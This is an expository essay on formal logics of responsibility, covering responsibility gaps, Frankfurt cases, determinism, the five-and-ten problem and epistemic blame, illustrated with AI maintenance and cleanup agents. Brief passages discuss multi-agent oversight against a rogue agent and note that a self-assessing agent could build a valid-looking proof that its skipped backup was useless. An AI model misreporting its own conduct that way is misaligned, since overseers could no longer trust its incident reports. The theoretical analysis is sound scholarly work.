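Jiang and Naumov work through an example with three factories that decide in the order A, B, C, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Each has 20 kg of pollutant, enough to kill the fish by itself.

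| What happens | First-order responsible | Second-order responsible | Third-order responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C | – | – |
| A holds back and B dumps, whatever C does | nobody | B | – |
| A dumps, whatever B and C do | nobody | nobody | A |

If A holds back and B dumps, B could have prevented the gap by holding back too, because C would then have been responsible for any deaths. If A dumps, B can no longer prevent the gap. If A had held back, a first-order gap would still have been possible, since B might have dumped, but someone would have been first- or second-order responsible if the fish died.

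Jiang and Naumov proved that when n agents act once each in a fixed order and some action profile avoids the outcome, the n-th-order gap is always empty, meaning that somebody is responsible at order n or lower. The proof starts from a safe profile and works backwards. If all the earlier agents have followed the profile, the last agent can complete it, and is first-order responsible if it does not. The agent before it can also follow the profile, which ensures that any harm has a first-order responsible agent. Each step back adds at most one order, and the first agent can always begin the safe profile. Shi had proved a weaker bound of N − 1, where N is the number of possible endings, for processes in which agents may act repeatedly. For three factories that each either dump or hold back, Shi's bound is seven and Jiang and Naumov's is three. Two orders are enough in some cases, though checking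 which order suffices can take a lot of computation.

The order of responsibility does not measure how serious an agent's contribution was. In the table, A's 20 kg is lethal by itself, yet A is only third-order responsible. If B and C had 10 kg each, A would be second-order responsible for the same act, simply because the later factories would have different options. Higher-order responsibility is more useful for identifying who left a process in a state where nobody would have to answer for the result. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews because the chair never assigned a reviewer. The chair is second-order responsible, and anyone looking only for a negligent reviewer would find nobody.

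### Processes without gaps

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, asked which processes have no first-order gap. They considered decisions with two possible results, yes and no, and required someone to be responsible whichever result occurs. An agent is a dictator at a point if it has a strategy there to guarantee yes and another to guarantee no. A process is an elected dictatorship if every path through it passes a point where some agent is a dictator. Under perfect information, where every agent knows all earlier moves, a process has no first-order gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

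A process with a dictator has no gaps, because the dictator could always have guaranteed the opposite result. To prove the converse, consider the first point on any path through a gap-free process at which some agent, Ann, can guarantee a result, say yes. Suppose she cannot also guarantee no. Then the process can continue with Ann following her strategy for yes and the others responding so that she never gains the power to guarantee no, and it ends in yes. Before that point, no one could guarantee anything. From that point on, no one else could guarantee no, because Ann could guarantee yes throughout. Nobody is therefore responsible for this yes, which contradicts the assumption that the process has no gaps. So Ann could also guarantee no, which makes her a dictator.

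Naumov and Tao illustrate the result with a dean who can decide a matter or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee either outcome, so none is ever responsible. The dean is responsible for every outcome, including those the committee chooses, because the dean could have decided the other way at the start.

The theorem requires someone to be responsible for good results as well as bad ones, so it is less discouraging for the prevention of harm than it sounds. In Naumov and Tao's example of a nuclear launch, the president must authorise the launch and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped them. If they do not fly, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. An incident review that counts only the launch as harmful will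 therefore find no gap, even though the process has no dictator. The equivalence also fails when there are three possible results, or when agents cannot see all the earlier moves.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) builds on this narrower aim. A process has k-oversight if at least k agents are counterfactually responsible for every harmful ending. One-oversight means there is no responsibility gap for harm. Two-oversight requires diffusion of responsibility, which other work treats as a defect. Here it is a safeguard, because harm can occur only if at least two agents fail to use their power to prevent it.

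Their example has six factories around three lakes. Each lake borders four factories, and its fish die only if all four discharge their waste into it. The factories act in turn, and each must discharge into one of two lakes. If one AI agent makes all six decisions, it alone is responsible for any deaths. In another version, three agents control two factories each, one of the first three to act and one of the last three. After three discharges, at most one lake can have received two. If none has, no lake can reach four. If one has, only that lake's fish can die, and only two of the remaining factories border it. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent could save the fish by using the other lake, so both are responsible if the fish die.

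Mohsen and Naumov proved that if any division of control gives k-oversight, some division among only k agents does too, and they give a fast algorithm for finding such a division. The algorithm ranks each point by roughly how many separate bad choices it would take to make harm unavoidable. A single step lowers the rank by at most one, and every decision point has an option that does not lower it. Suppose agent 1 controls all points of rank 1, agent 2 all points of rank 2, and so on. Then a process that starts at rank k can reach harm only if each of the k agents lowers the rank when it could have avoided doing so.

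Mohsen and Naumov present two-oversight as a defence against a single rogue agent. It requires only that two agents each had the power to prevent the harm. Two copies of the same model could easily make the same mistake, and an agent that relies on its peer may check less carefully.

### When a backup device removes the alternative

All of these results assume that responsibility requires an alternative. Frankfurt called this assumption the principle of alternate possibilities and rejected it, although papers on responsibility gaps often quote it as his own definition of responsibility. In the main example in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide and will intervene, perhaps by hypnosis or brain manipulation, only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons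 to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt thought it unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did.

Suppose a similar device, a hidden script, cancels any backup that the maintenance agent starts. The agent, unaware of the script, skips the backup to save time, the operator runs the migration, and the records are lost. On the guarantee reading, the agent could not have prevented the loss. On the others-fixed reading, the answer depends on how the modeller describes the script. A backup would have saved the data if the model includes only what the script did that night, which was nothing, but not if it includes the script's rule of cancelling any backup.

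*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) considers a case in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have made him shoot Smith. The paper counts the poisoning as a cause of Smith's death, but Jones's degree of blameworthiness depends on how likely Black was to fail. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness is zero, even though he meant to kill. The paper supports this with the example of a voter whose candidate the army would have installed anyway. Zero seems right for the voter but is much harder to accept for the poisoner. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) finds nothing puzzling in the causal structure of such cases, so the remaining dispute is whether causing a death one could not have prevented is enough for blame.

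Defenders of the principle have looked for an alternative that Black leaves open to Jones. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Frankfurt suggested a twitch of the face. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" reply, which holds that the sign is something Jones does and can avoid, so he still has a small alternative. But Frankfurt had written that early phases like the twitch are not part of the decision or the action. If Jones does not control the twitch, it is hard to see how his responsibility could depend on it.

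A specification could adopt this reply by changing the outcome it tests from the loss itself to a loss that follows the agent's decision to skip the backup. The agent could have avoided that outcome by trying to take a backup, even though the loss would still have happened. But this test is too easy to meet, because an agent that skipped a backup after the only disk had died would also count as responsible for a loss that nobody could have prevented by then.

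The dilemma defence challenges the example itself. If the sign does not settle what Jones will decide, he can still decide otherwise after giving it, so Black has not removed the alternative. If the sign does settle it, anyone who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. Loutensock describes the philosopher Carl Ginet's version in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*. Ginet argues that if Jones could have avoided the sign, knew how to, and knew what it meant, he is responsible for letting it occur but not for killing Smith. If any of these conditions fails, Ginet argues, the example assumes what it is supposed to prove.

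A specification that follows the dilemma defence can still require an alternative, but it has to state when the agent had one. Once a sign has settled the decision, the agent has only one choice left, though it may have had several earlier. Shi's definition allows for this because the safe point can be anywhere along the history. If Frankfurt is right, the formula still correctly describes what the agent could have prevented, but being unable to prevent an outcome does not excuse the agent.

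The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a moral argument for keeping the principle, that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. It adds that ideas of fairness are themselves tied to praise and blame, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubts the principle. A specification is safest if it reports the available alternatives and leaves blame to a separate judgment.

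### What to report when the answer is "nobody"

On the guarantee reading, "nobody could have prevented it" is true both of the double refusal of clemency and of a disk that had died the day before. An agent's report should separate these cases by stating whether the outcome was inevitable or whether some group could have prevented it, and by naming the smallest such group. It should also state what the agent did and whether that guaranteed the outcome. For example, a board that reported only that it could not have saved the prisoner would leave out that its refusal was enough to ensure his death.

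Sometimes no individual action guaranteed the outcome either. Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all vote to kill it. No one could have saved the cat alone, and no single vote ensured its death. "Best-effort" responsibility still applies to all three, because voting to spare the cat could never have made its death more likely and might have saved it, depending on how the others voted. The idea works only when everyone acts once and at the same time, but in those cases an agent can use it to report accurately on its own conduct.

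Suppose two cleanup agents delete the same folder at the same moment. Each should report that its own command was enough to delete the folder, that holding back alone would not have saved it because the other agent also deleted it, and that the folder would have survived if both had held back. The report should also cover the administrator who gave them permission to delete. If the work required at least one agent to have that permission, the administrator could not have guaranteed the folder's survival. But if only one agent had received permission, that agent could have guaranteed the folder's survival and would have been responsible for deleting it. The administrator is therefore second-order responsible, and can close this gap in responsibility by withdrawing one of the two permissions.

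## What "could" means for a program whose action is determined

In the models so far, the maintenance agent had two choices, to take the backup or to skip it. But the agent is a program. Its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its input and its random seed (the number from which it computes its apparently random draws) together determine a single output. On the night of the loss, that output was to skip the backup.

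In STIT terms, a complete description of the program removes h1 and h2 from the model, because the agent takes a backup on both. The remaining histories, h3 and h4, belong to the agent's only choice. That choice does not rule out the loss, so the agent could not have prevented it on the guarantee reading. It also could not have done so on the others-fixed reading, because the operator's choice to run the migration now contains only h3 and ensures the loss by itself. The operator therefore now sees to the loss alone, despite having done nothing new. If physics also fixes the operator's behaviour, h3 is the only history and nobody could have prevented anything.

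This argument would clear any deterministic program of responsibility for any outcome. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* raises the same puzzle about decisions. If a procedure will select exactly one action, what "would happen" if it selected another?

Determinism means that only one future is physically possible, given the complete state of the world. The objection from determinism also assumes that an agent in such a world has only one possible course of action. The philosopher Christian List rejects that assumption in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012), because questions about what an agent can do refer to a coarser description of the world than physics provides.

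### Branching from coarser descriptions

In List's model, a history assigns a state to each time, and a set of histories is deterministic if any two that agree up to some time agree completely. Any difference at the agent level requires a difference at the low level, but several low-level states may correspond to the same agent-level state.

The backup case needs only two times and four complete states of the machine and the operator.

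| Complete state at 9 pm | What has happened by 10 pm | Agent-level state at 9 pm | Agent-level history |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | backup, run | backup due, migration ready | h1 |
| w2 | backup, delay | backup due, migration ready | h2 |
| w3 | skip, run | backup due, migration ready | h3 |
| w4 | skip, delay | backup due, migration ready | h4 |

The low-level histories start in different states, and each of those states has only one continuation, so the low level is deterministic. At the agent level, all four histories start in the same state and then branch. This is the original model, in which the agent chooses between {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, and ◇[a]¬p is again true on h3.

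Anyone can create branches by leaving details out of a description, so the account needs a rule about which details may be omitted. If the description omitted whether the disk still worked, it would imply that the agent "could" have saved data from a dead disk. List's rule is to use the states that appear in our best theory of agency. For people, he takes this to be some form of psychological decision theory. Such theories give an agent a set of options, and List argues that these options are as real as the beliefs and desires the theories include. He accepts that his view would fail if psychology were deterministic.

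That concession matters more for programs than for people. At temperature 0, a language model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one). *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) treats a model with this setting as a function from prompts to outputs, at least approximately. If the best theory of the maintenance agent takes the whole prompt as its state, the agent has no alternatives at that level either. If the best theory includes only the agent's belief that a backup was due and its desire to finish quickly, many prompts fit, and some of them may lead to a backup. Engineers can use both descriptions, so List's rule may not select one. *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (Gebharter, 2019) raises a more general objection. It uses a probabilistic model built on List's assumptions to argue that physical determinism does rule out agent-level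 alternatives.

A more modest version does not require finding a best theory. List draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who held that "can" always has an implicit "in view of". In her example, a judge wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a professor objects that, given the whole situation of the crime, he could not. The professor has answered a different question, because the judge meant "given certain aspects of the situation". Likewise, the maintenance agent could not have taken a backup in view of its code, input and seed, but it could have in view of its permissions, tools and information. People reviewing an incident normally mean "could" in the second sense. Bondi Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks philosophers still underrate this appeal to context, although he calls List's agent-level version questionable.

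### Options as what a search considers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, explains "could" through early planning programs in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). Such a program has an initial state, a goal and a list of actions. It searches through sequences of actions and collects the states they lead to. It has to treat the actions as available, or it would have nothing to search. "I could reach X" then means that the program has found a sequence of actions leading to X. Even a deterministic program cannot skip the search and go straight to the action it will choose, because it has to compare the actions to determine which one that is.

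On this account, "I could jump off the cliff" and "it is physically impossible that I will jump" can both be true. The first means that jumping is one of the actions the agent's decision procedure can evaluate, and the second describes what the procedure will select.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, put a similar idea into formulas. A function Result(a, s) gives the situation that follows if action a occurs in situation s. It covers every available action without settling which one occurs, so it is a small branching-time theory. A second formula makes the selection:

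Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the agent prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise

In McCarthy's example, greedy John ends up with $2 million if he does A1 and $1 million if he does A2. Result gives him two options, and the complete theory implies that he does A1. The branching is in the theory John uses to decide, and the world need not branch.

McCarthy's criterion depends on a program's structure, not just its behaviour. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares moves has options in his sense, while one that looks up the same moves in a table has none. This makes the criterion hard to apply to a language model that issues a command without writing out any alternatives, because the command doesn't show whether the model compared any.

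It also gives the wrong result for negligence. If the maintenance agent skipped the backup because it never considered taking one, the backup was not among the options it evaluated, and the agent would be excused for having thought too little. An incident review should count the actions the agent was in a position to take, whether or not it considered them. *Free Will – Even for Robots* (McCarthy, 2000), an earlier essay, comes closer to this because it ties what an agent can do to its causal position, not its internal structure.

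### "Would have, had it chosen to"

G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer analysed the ability to do otherwise as a conditional: if the agent had chosen or tried to do otherwise, it would have succeeded. Determinism does not make this false, because the conditional concerns what would follow from a different choice, not whether that choice was possible. An engineer can test the conditional by issuing the backup command with the agent's permissions. The test would also expose a hidden script that cancels backups, as in the Frankfurt-style case.

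The classic counterexample, which List adapts from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, shows that "can" must mean more than "would succeed if it tried". Suppose an agent does not try to do X, and that if it does not try, it cannot do X. Then the agent cannot do X, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. List also describes someone with an obsession so deep that they are incapable of trying anything else. This person might have succeeded at something else if they had tried, but few people would say that they could have acted otherwise.

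A program can be in the same position. Suppose a developer blocks the agent from ever producing the backup command but leaves the command working. If the agent had chosen the backup, the backup would have run. But no prompt or reasoning could have led the agent to choose it, so blaming its judgement would be a mistake.

In a footnote, List considers combining the two ideas, so that an agent can do something only if it is possible at the agent level and the agent would succeed if it tried. This is probably the most useful definition for an incident review. Under it, the maintenance agent could have taken a backup if the backup command was among the outputs available to it, given its situation at a stated level of description, and if the command would have worked. The first condition fails in the case of the blocked command, and the second fails in the case of the cancelling script.

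### Another seed is not another decision

Random sampling might seem a simpler way to supply the missing alternative. A language model normally computes a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random, so the maintenance agent might skip the backup with one random seed and take it with another.

But the agent does not choose its seed. If a modeller treats the draw as chance at the moment of action, h1 and h2 become possible again, but all four histories belong to a single choice because nothing the agent does selects among them. Sampling therefore adds histories but no choices, so on the guarantee reading the agent still could not have prevented the loss. The others-fixed formula is misleading here, as it was for the shattered bottle. The operator's choice to run the migration now leaves h1 open, so the formula is true even though the agent had no alternative.

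Yudkowsky uses the example of a heart attack to separate two meanings of "could". Saying that you could have one at any moment is a claim about probability, while saying that you could have one whenever you liked would be a claim about control. He adds that someone who decided at random would hardly control the decision.

Beckers gives a related reason for leaving seeds out of counterfactual questions. Suppose a language model uses the time of execution as its seed and answers a prompt on Tuesday. If the causal model includes the seed, the answer to "What would it most likely have answered to a different prompt?" can change entirely when we add "and if it had been Wednesday", even though the day is irrelevant to what the questioner wants to know. Beckers therefore represents sampling as genuine chance, and proves that the counterfactual distribution of outputs for a changed prompt is then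 the language model's ordinary distribution for that prompt. If the prompt stays the same, his semantics returns the actual output, so another draw does not count as an alternative.

Different seeds may also produce different wordings of the same action. For the maintenance agent, *take the backup now* and *run the backup* would be the same option. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) therefore works with an action's meaning instead of its exact tokens.

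Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining differences mainly to how busy the server is. The number of requests the server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. The server produces the same outputs when it processes exactly the same set of requests together. If a stranger's request happened to cause the maintenance agent to skip a backup it would otherwise have taken, the agent would have had another possible output without having another decision to make.

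### The five-and-ten problem

A deterministic agent might try to assess its options by proving what each would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show in *Embedded Agency* how this can fail, using a simple case. An agent, program A, can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Its environment is a program U that returns whatever amount A takes. A can refer to the source code of both programs.

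A searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A takes 5, U returns x, and if A takes 10, U returns y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If A searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though taking the $10 would yield $10.

The explanation uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Here P is the statement "if A takes 5, U returns 5, and if A takes 10, U returns 0".

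1. Suppose P is provable. A's search then finds a proof in which 5 is greater than 0, so A takes the $5.
2. U returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever its second part says, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable, and the system can carry out this reasoning itself.
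5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Real proof searches have limits, so step 5 needs a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives one for programs that search for proofs about each other. Self-fulfilling proofs can be useful for such programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem ensures that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other.

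Demski and Garrabrant call the proof that A finds "spurious". Every step is valid, but the proof does not establish what A would have received by taking the $10. The conditional "if A takes 10, U returns 0" is true only because A does not take the $10. More thinking will not correct the mistake, because finding the proof causes A not to take the $10, which makes the conditional true.

Uncertainty often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can reason the same way within that 95%. Uncertainty can also produce absurd expectations. An agent that almost always takes the left path may believe it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect going right to be disastrous. Making the agent occasionally act at random would give it experience of the other action, but only of taking it unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a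 security guard's one-off random theft might go unpunished, but an employer who could read the guard's source code would never hire a guard who stole as a matter of policy.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains another remedy, in which the agent defies any proof about what it will do. If it proves that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. The online discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* calls this the "chicken rule". As long as the proof system is consistent, the agent never finds a proof of its own action before acting, so it cannot dismiss an option by proving that it won't choose that option.

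None of this protects an agent that assesses itself after an incident, because by then its action is in the log. From the entry "the agent skipped the backup", ordinary logic yields both "if the agent took the backup, the data were lost" and "if the agent took the backup, the data survived", without Löb's theorem. An agent that proved the first could report that a backup would have been useless, and an auditor who checked the proof would find no error. A valid proof of such a conditional is therefore evidence about what the agent could have prevented only if it doesn't use the fact that the agent skipped the backup.

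### Setting the action from outside

People who write down the five-and-ten problem can easily see that $10 is better. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because those people are outside the problem. They have already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a gap where the agent goes, so they can put a different agent in the gap and see what happens.

An outside modeller of the backup case does the same with the agent's action. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes deleting the equation that determines the action in a structural causal model and setting the action to a constant. Anything the action does not influence stays the same. The modeller never has to derive "backup" from code that produces "skip", and so avoids a contradiction from which anything would follow. In the online discussion *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, one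 participant builds this into the agent. The prover has no access to the agent's source code and, for each action, assumes that the agent takes it. An agent reviewing its own log could likewise treat its past action as an input it can change, as if the log belonged to another program.

This method does not require the other action to have been physically possible. Khaitovich (2021), in *Counterfactuals in Branching Time*, suggests that a determinist can read the branches of a tree as possible "local miracles", the philosopher David Lewis's term for small departures from the laws of nature after which events take a different course. According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, many philosophers are unwilling to deny that the laws are fixed, even to defend free will. A modeller who deletes an equation only to compare outcomes does not have to deny this.

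The method works less well when the environment contains copies of the agent. A reply in *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly says that a proposed fix for the five-and-ten problem amounts to a causal intervention and may fail on other decision problems. Suppose the two cleanup agents that deleted the same folder were deterministic copies with the same input. The folder is still lost if a modeller changes only one agent's command, but it survives if the modeller changes their shared instructions, because both agents then hold back.

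The choice between these changes also affects the two readings of "could have prevented". If the model includes only what identical copies can do, they either both delete or both hold back, and independence of agents fails. Each agent could then have saved the folder on the guarantee reading, because whenever one holds back, the other does too, but neither could have on the others-fixed reading, because the other's deletion ensures the loss. Whoever reports on such a case should state whether they considered a change to one command or to the instructions behind both, since a developer trying to prevent a repeat would usually want to know about the instructions.

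## Adding what the agent knew

Suppose an agent has one attempt to open a safe before a timer burns the documents inside. The safe has a six-digit code, and the agent has no information about it. The agent enters a wrong code, and the documents burn. One of the million possible codes would have opened the safe whatever anyone else did, so on both readings the agent could have prevented the loss, although it could have found that code only by luck.

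In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) treats inability as a ground for excuses, but defines it as having no action that guarantees the result. By that definition the agent was able to open the safe, so its excuse has to be ignorance.

Naumov and Tao discuss drawing straws, a real procedure with the same structure, which settled a tied election for a seat on Northumberland County Council in 2017. Alice holds a long and a short straw so that they look alike, and Bob draws one. The other straw would have given the opposite result, so on the guarantee reading he is responsible for his own bad luck. They reject this verdict and require that the agent also knew which strategy would have prevented the outcome.

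### Two disks

In the backup case so far, taking a backup always worked. Suppose instead that the server has two backup disks, one of which has failed, and that the agent has time to write to only one. The agent has no evidence about which disk works. The data are still lost only if the operator runs the migration without a usable backup.

| Agent's action | If disk 1 works | If disk 2 works |
|---|---|---|
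| Write to disk 1 | data survive whatever the operator does | data lost if the migration runs |
| Write to disk 2 | data lost if the migration runs | data survive whatever the operator does |
| Skip the backup | data lost if the migration runs | data lost if the migration runs |

That night, disk 1 works, the agent skips the backup, and the operator runs the migration. Without a knowledge clause, the agent could have prevented the loss, because writing to disk 1 would have guaranteed that the data survived. The knowledge clause requires one action that works in every situation the agent could not tell apart from the actual one. No row of the table has "survive" in both columns, so the agent could not knowingly have prevented the loss.

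The operator does not have this excuse, because delaying the migration saves the data whichever disk works. The agent would not have it either if one of its commands wrote to both disks.

### Uniform strategies

A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) states this condition in terms of what the agent observes. Uniformity rules out "write to whichever disk works", which the agent could not have followed.

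An agent can ensure a result by a uniform strategy without knowing that the strategy ensures it, as *Representing Strategies* (2016) points out. "Write to disk 1" is a uniform strategy, and it would have saved the data that night, but the agent had no reason to expect that. The knowledge clause therefore needs a uniform strategy that succeeds from every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

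When an agent can act several times, such a strategy can include gathering information. If the agent had time to test the disks, it could have followed the plan "test both, then write to the one that passes". This plan is uniform because the agent can use the test result to tell the two situations apart before choosing a disk, and the plan works in both. The agent would then have known how to prevent the loss even if it never learned which disk worked, and choosing not to run the test would not excuse it.

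*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) applies the condition at each point along the actual history. If the agent knew at 8 pm that disk 1 worked and had time to use it, it is responsible for the loss even if it had forgotten this by 9 pm. Naumov and Tao add a rule for agents that will forget something, such as jurors whom a judge tells to ignore evidence. An agent need not know how to act while it is confused, as long as everything it might do then leaves it able to prevent the outcome.

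### Knowing that an action exists and knowing which one it is

The two-disk agent knew that some action would save the data. It did not know which. With K_a for "the agent knows that", and p again for data loss, these are different formulas:

- K_a ◇[a]¬p: the agent knows that it has an action that guarantees the data's survival.
- ◇K_a[a]¬p: the agent has an action with which it would knowingly guarantee the data's survival.

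K_a φ is true at m/h if φ is true at every moment and history that the agent cannot tell apart from m/h. The agent can tell its own actions apart, but not the two disk situations. K_a ◇[a]¬p is true because each situation contains an action that works. ◇K_a[a]¬p is false because, whichever disk the agent wrote to, it could not rule out that the other was the working one. If the agent had suspected that both disks were dead, K_a ◇[a]¬p would also be false, and only ◇[a]¬p, the guarantee reading without knowledge, would remain true.

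Philosophers say an agent has *de dicto* knowledge when it knows that some suitable action exists, and *de re* knowledge when it knows of a particular action that it is suitable. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) expresses this difference by changing the order of "knows" and "there is a move", and notes that *de dicto* knowledge does not guarantee that an agent can carry out the strategy. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) sets out both conditions and a weaker one that requires only a uniform strategy. The two-disk agent meets the weaker condition and the *de dicto* condition, but not the *de re* condition. It is excused only under the *de re* condition, so specifying only "under imperfect information" does not settle whether it is excused.

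### A logic of knowledge and blame

In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao build the *de re* condition into their operator B. Their games now begin in one of several initial states, some of which an agent may be unable to distinguish. As before, coalition C is to blame for φ only if φ happened and C had a combination of actions that would have ruled it out, but that combination must work from every initial state that C cannot distinguish from the actual initial state.

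For a single agent this corresponds to φ ∧ ◇K_a[a]¬φ.

Their example is a truck with failed brakes approaching an intersection. A car can avoid it by speeding up if the truck is slow, or by slowing down if the truck is fast. Suppose the truck is slow, but the car slows down and they collide. A human driver who could not judge the truck's speed is not to blame, but a self-driving car that had received the speed by radio is, even though it did the same thing with the same result.

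Naumov and Tao prove that nine axioms, with two rules of inference, capture this logic completely. Several come from their earlier logic without knowledge, but the three that connect blame with other statements change:

- **Joint Responsibility.** It is no longer enough that each of the two coalitions is to blame on some play. Each must be to blame on a play that it could not rule out beforehand.
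- **Blame for Known Cause.** K_C(φ → ψ) → (B_C ψ → (φ → B_C φ)). Suppose the payroll run fails, and it can fail only if data are lost. An agent that knew how to save the data is also to blame for the payroll failure, provided it knew of this dependence. Otherwise, for all it knew, the payroll might have failed with the data intact.
- **Knowledge of Fairness.** B_C φ → K_C(φ → B_C φ). A coalition that is to blame for φ knew beforehand that it would be to blame if φ happened.

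Knowledge of Fairness holds because the preventive action has to work from every state the coalition cannot tell apart from the actual one, so it has such an action in all of those states or in none. An agent could therefore have worked out its verdict in advance, as it could on the plain guarantee reading. But the verdict no longer carries over to a night when the agent had different information. The axiom also does not require the agent to know that φ happened. Naumov and Tao point out that a murderer can be to blame for a death without knowing that the victim died.

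Taking knowledge into account creates new responsibility gaps. Bob is no longer responsible for the straw he draws, and neither is Alice, who cannot control his choice, so no one is responsible for any result of the draw. Elected dictatorships also no longer match gap-free processes exactly. Naumov and Tao show that a process has no gap if every path passes a point where someone knows how to force yes and also how to force no. The converse fails, because a gap-free process guarantees only that every path passes a point where someone can force either result and knows how to force at least one of them.

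### What the agent ought to have done

The knowledge clause excuses the two-disk agent for the loss, but the agent did not try to save the data. To criticise it for that, we need an account of what it ought to have done given what it knew. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) develops one from puzzles by Horty. In one puzzle, someone hides a coin, and an agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. The agent wins €10 for a correct bet and nothing for a wrong bet or for not betting.

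An action is among the best in a situation unless some alternative is sure to do at least as well and may do better. The agent *objectively* ought to bring about whatever all the best actions bring about. If the coin shows heads, the only best action is to bet on heads, and if it shows tails, to bet on tails. Either way the best action wins, so the agent objectively ought to win and knows that it ought to. This is useless as advice because it doesn't indicate which bet to make.

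What an agent *subjectively* ought to do depends on how each action compares with its alternatives across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. Betting on heads is then no better or worse than betting on tails, and neither wins in both situations, so it is false that the agent subjectively ought to win. An agent can knowingly do whatever it subjectively ought to do, but not always what it objectively ought to do.

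Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also list refusing to bet among the subjectively best actions, but their own definition excludes it, because betting on heads never pays less than refusing and sometimes pays more. The agent therefore subjectively ought to bet, but not on either side in particular. If refusing paid €10 instead, it would be the only subjectively best action, but the agent would have no objective obligation to refuse, since a correct bet would pay just as much.

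The two-disk case has the same structure as the original puzzle. Whatever the operator does, writing to disk 1 is at least as good as skipping in both situations, and it is better if disk 1 works and the migration runs. So the agent subjectively ought to have written to one of the disks.

### Combining action, knowledge, intention and obligation

Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, puts these notions into one STIT language and adds an operator I_a for what the agent intends. The formulas distinguish three kinds of responsibility, and an agent can bear each kind by contributing to an outcome or failing to prevent it.

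| Kind | By contribution | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [a]φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ |
| Informational | K_a[a]φ ∧ ◇K_a[a]¬φ | φ ∧ K_a¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K_a[a]¬φ |
| Motivational | K_a[a]φ ∧ I_a[a]φ ∧ ◇K_a[a]¬φ | φ ∧ K_a¬[a]¬φ ∧ I_a¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K_a[a]¬φ |

Causal responsibility by omission is the guarantee reading. Informational responsibility by omission also requires that the agent knew it was not ruling out φ, and that it could knowingly have ruled φ out. Motivational responsibility also requires that the agent intended not to rule φ out.

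Blame is most serious when the agent had both an objective and a subjective obligation to prevent the outcome, less serious when it had only the subjective obligation, and less serious still when it had only the objective one. Within each level, blame is lowest for purely causal responsibility and highest for motivational responsibility.

In the two-disk case, the agent objectively ought to have saved the data, but not subjectively, and it was only causally responsible for the loss, so its blame for the loss is close to the minimum. It is much more to blame for not attempting a backup, because it both objectively and subjectively ought to have attempted one, knew that it wasn't doing so, and could knowingly have done so. In an honest report, the agent would excuse itself for the loss but admit that it didn't attempt a backup.

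Most of the excuses come from the clause ◇K_a[a]¬φ, whose effect Ramírez Abarca calls "leniency on blameworthy agents". *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) presents an earlier version of the logic without this clause. In that version, an agent that skips the backup is informationally responsible for the loss because it knows that it is not protecting the data, but an agent that writes to the failed disk by mistake is not, because for all it knows the data are safe. The later formulas excuse both agents for the loss, so they don't distinguish a wrong guess from no attempt unless someone also asks about the attempt.

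The intention operator is less convincing. In these models, an agent that intends something also intends everything it knows that thing involves. If an agent intends to skip the backup only to save time, but knows that skipping it leaves the data unprotected, then it also intends to leave the data unprotected. Many people would distinguish that agent from one that skips the backup in order to put the data at risk.

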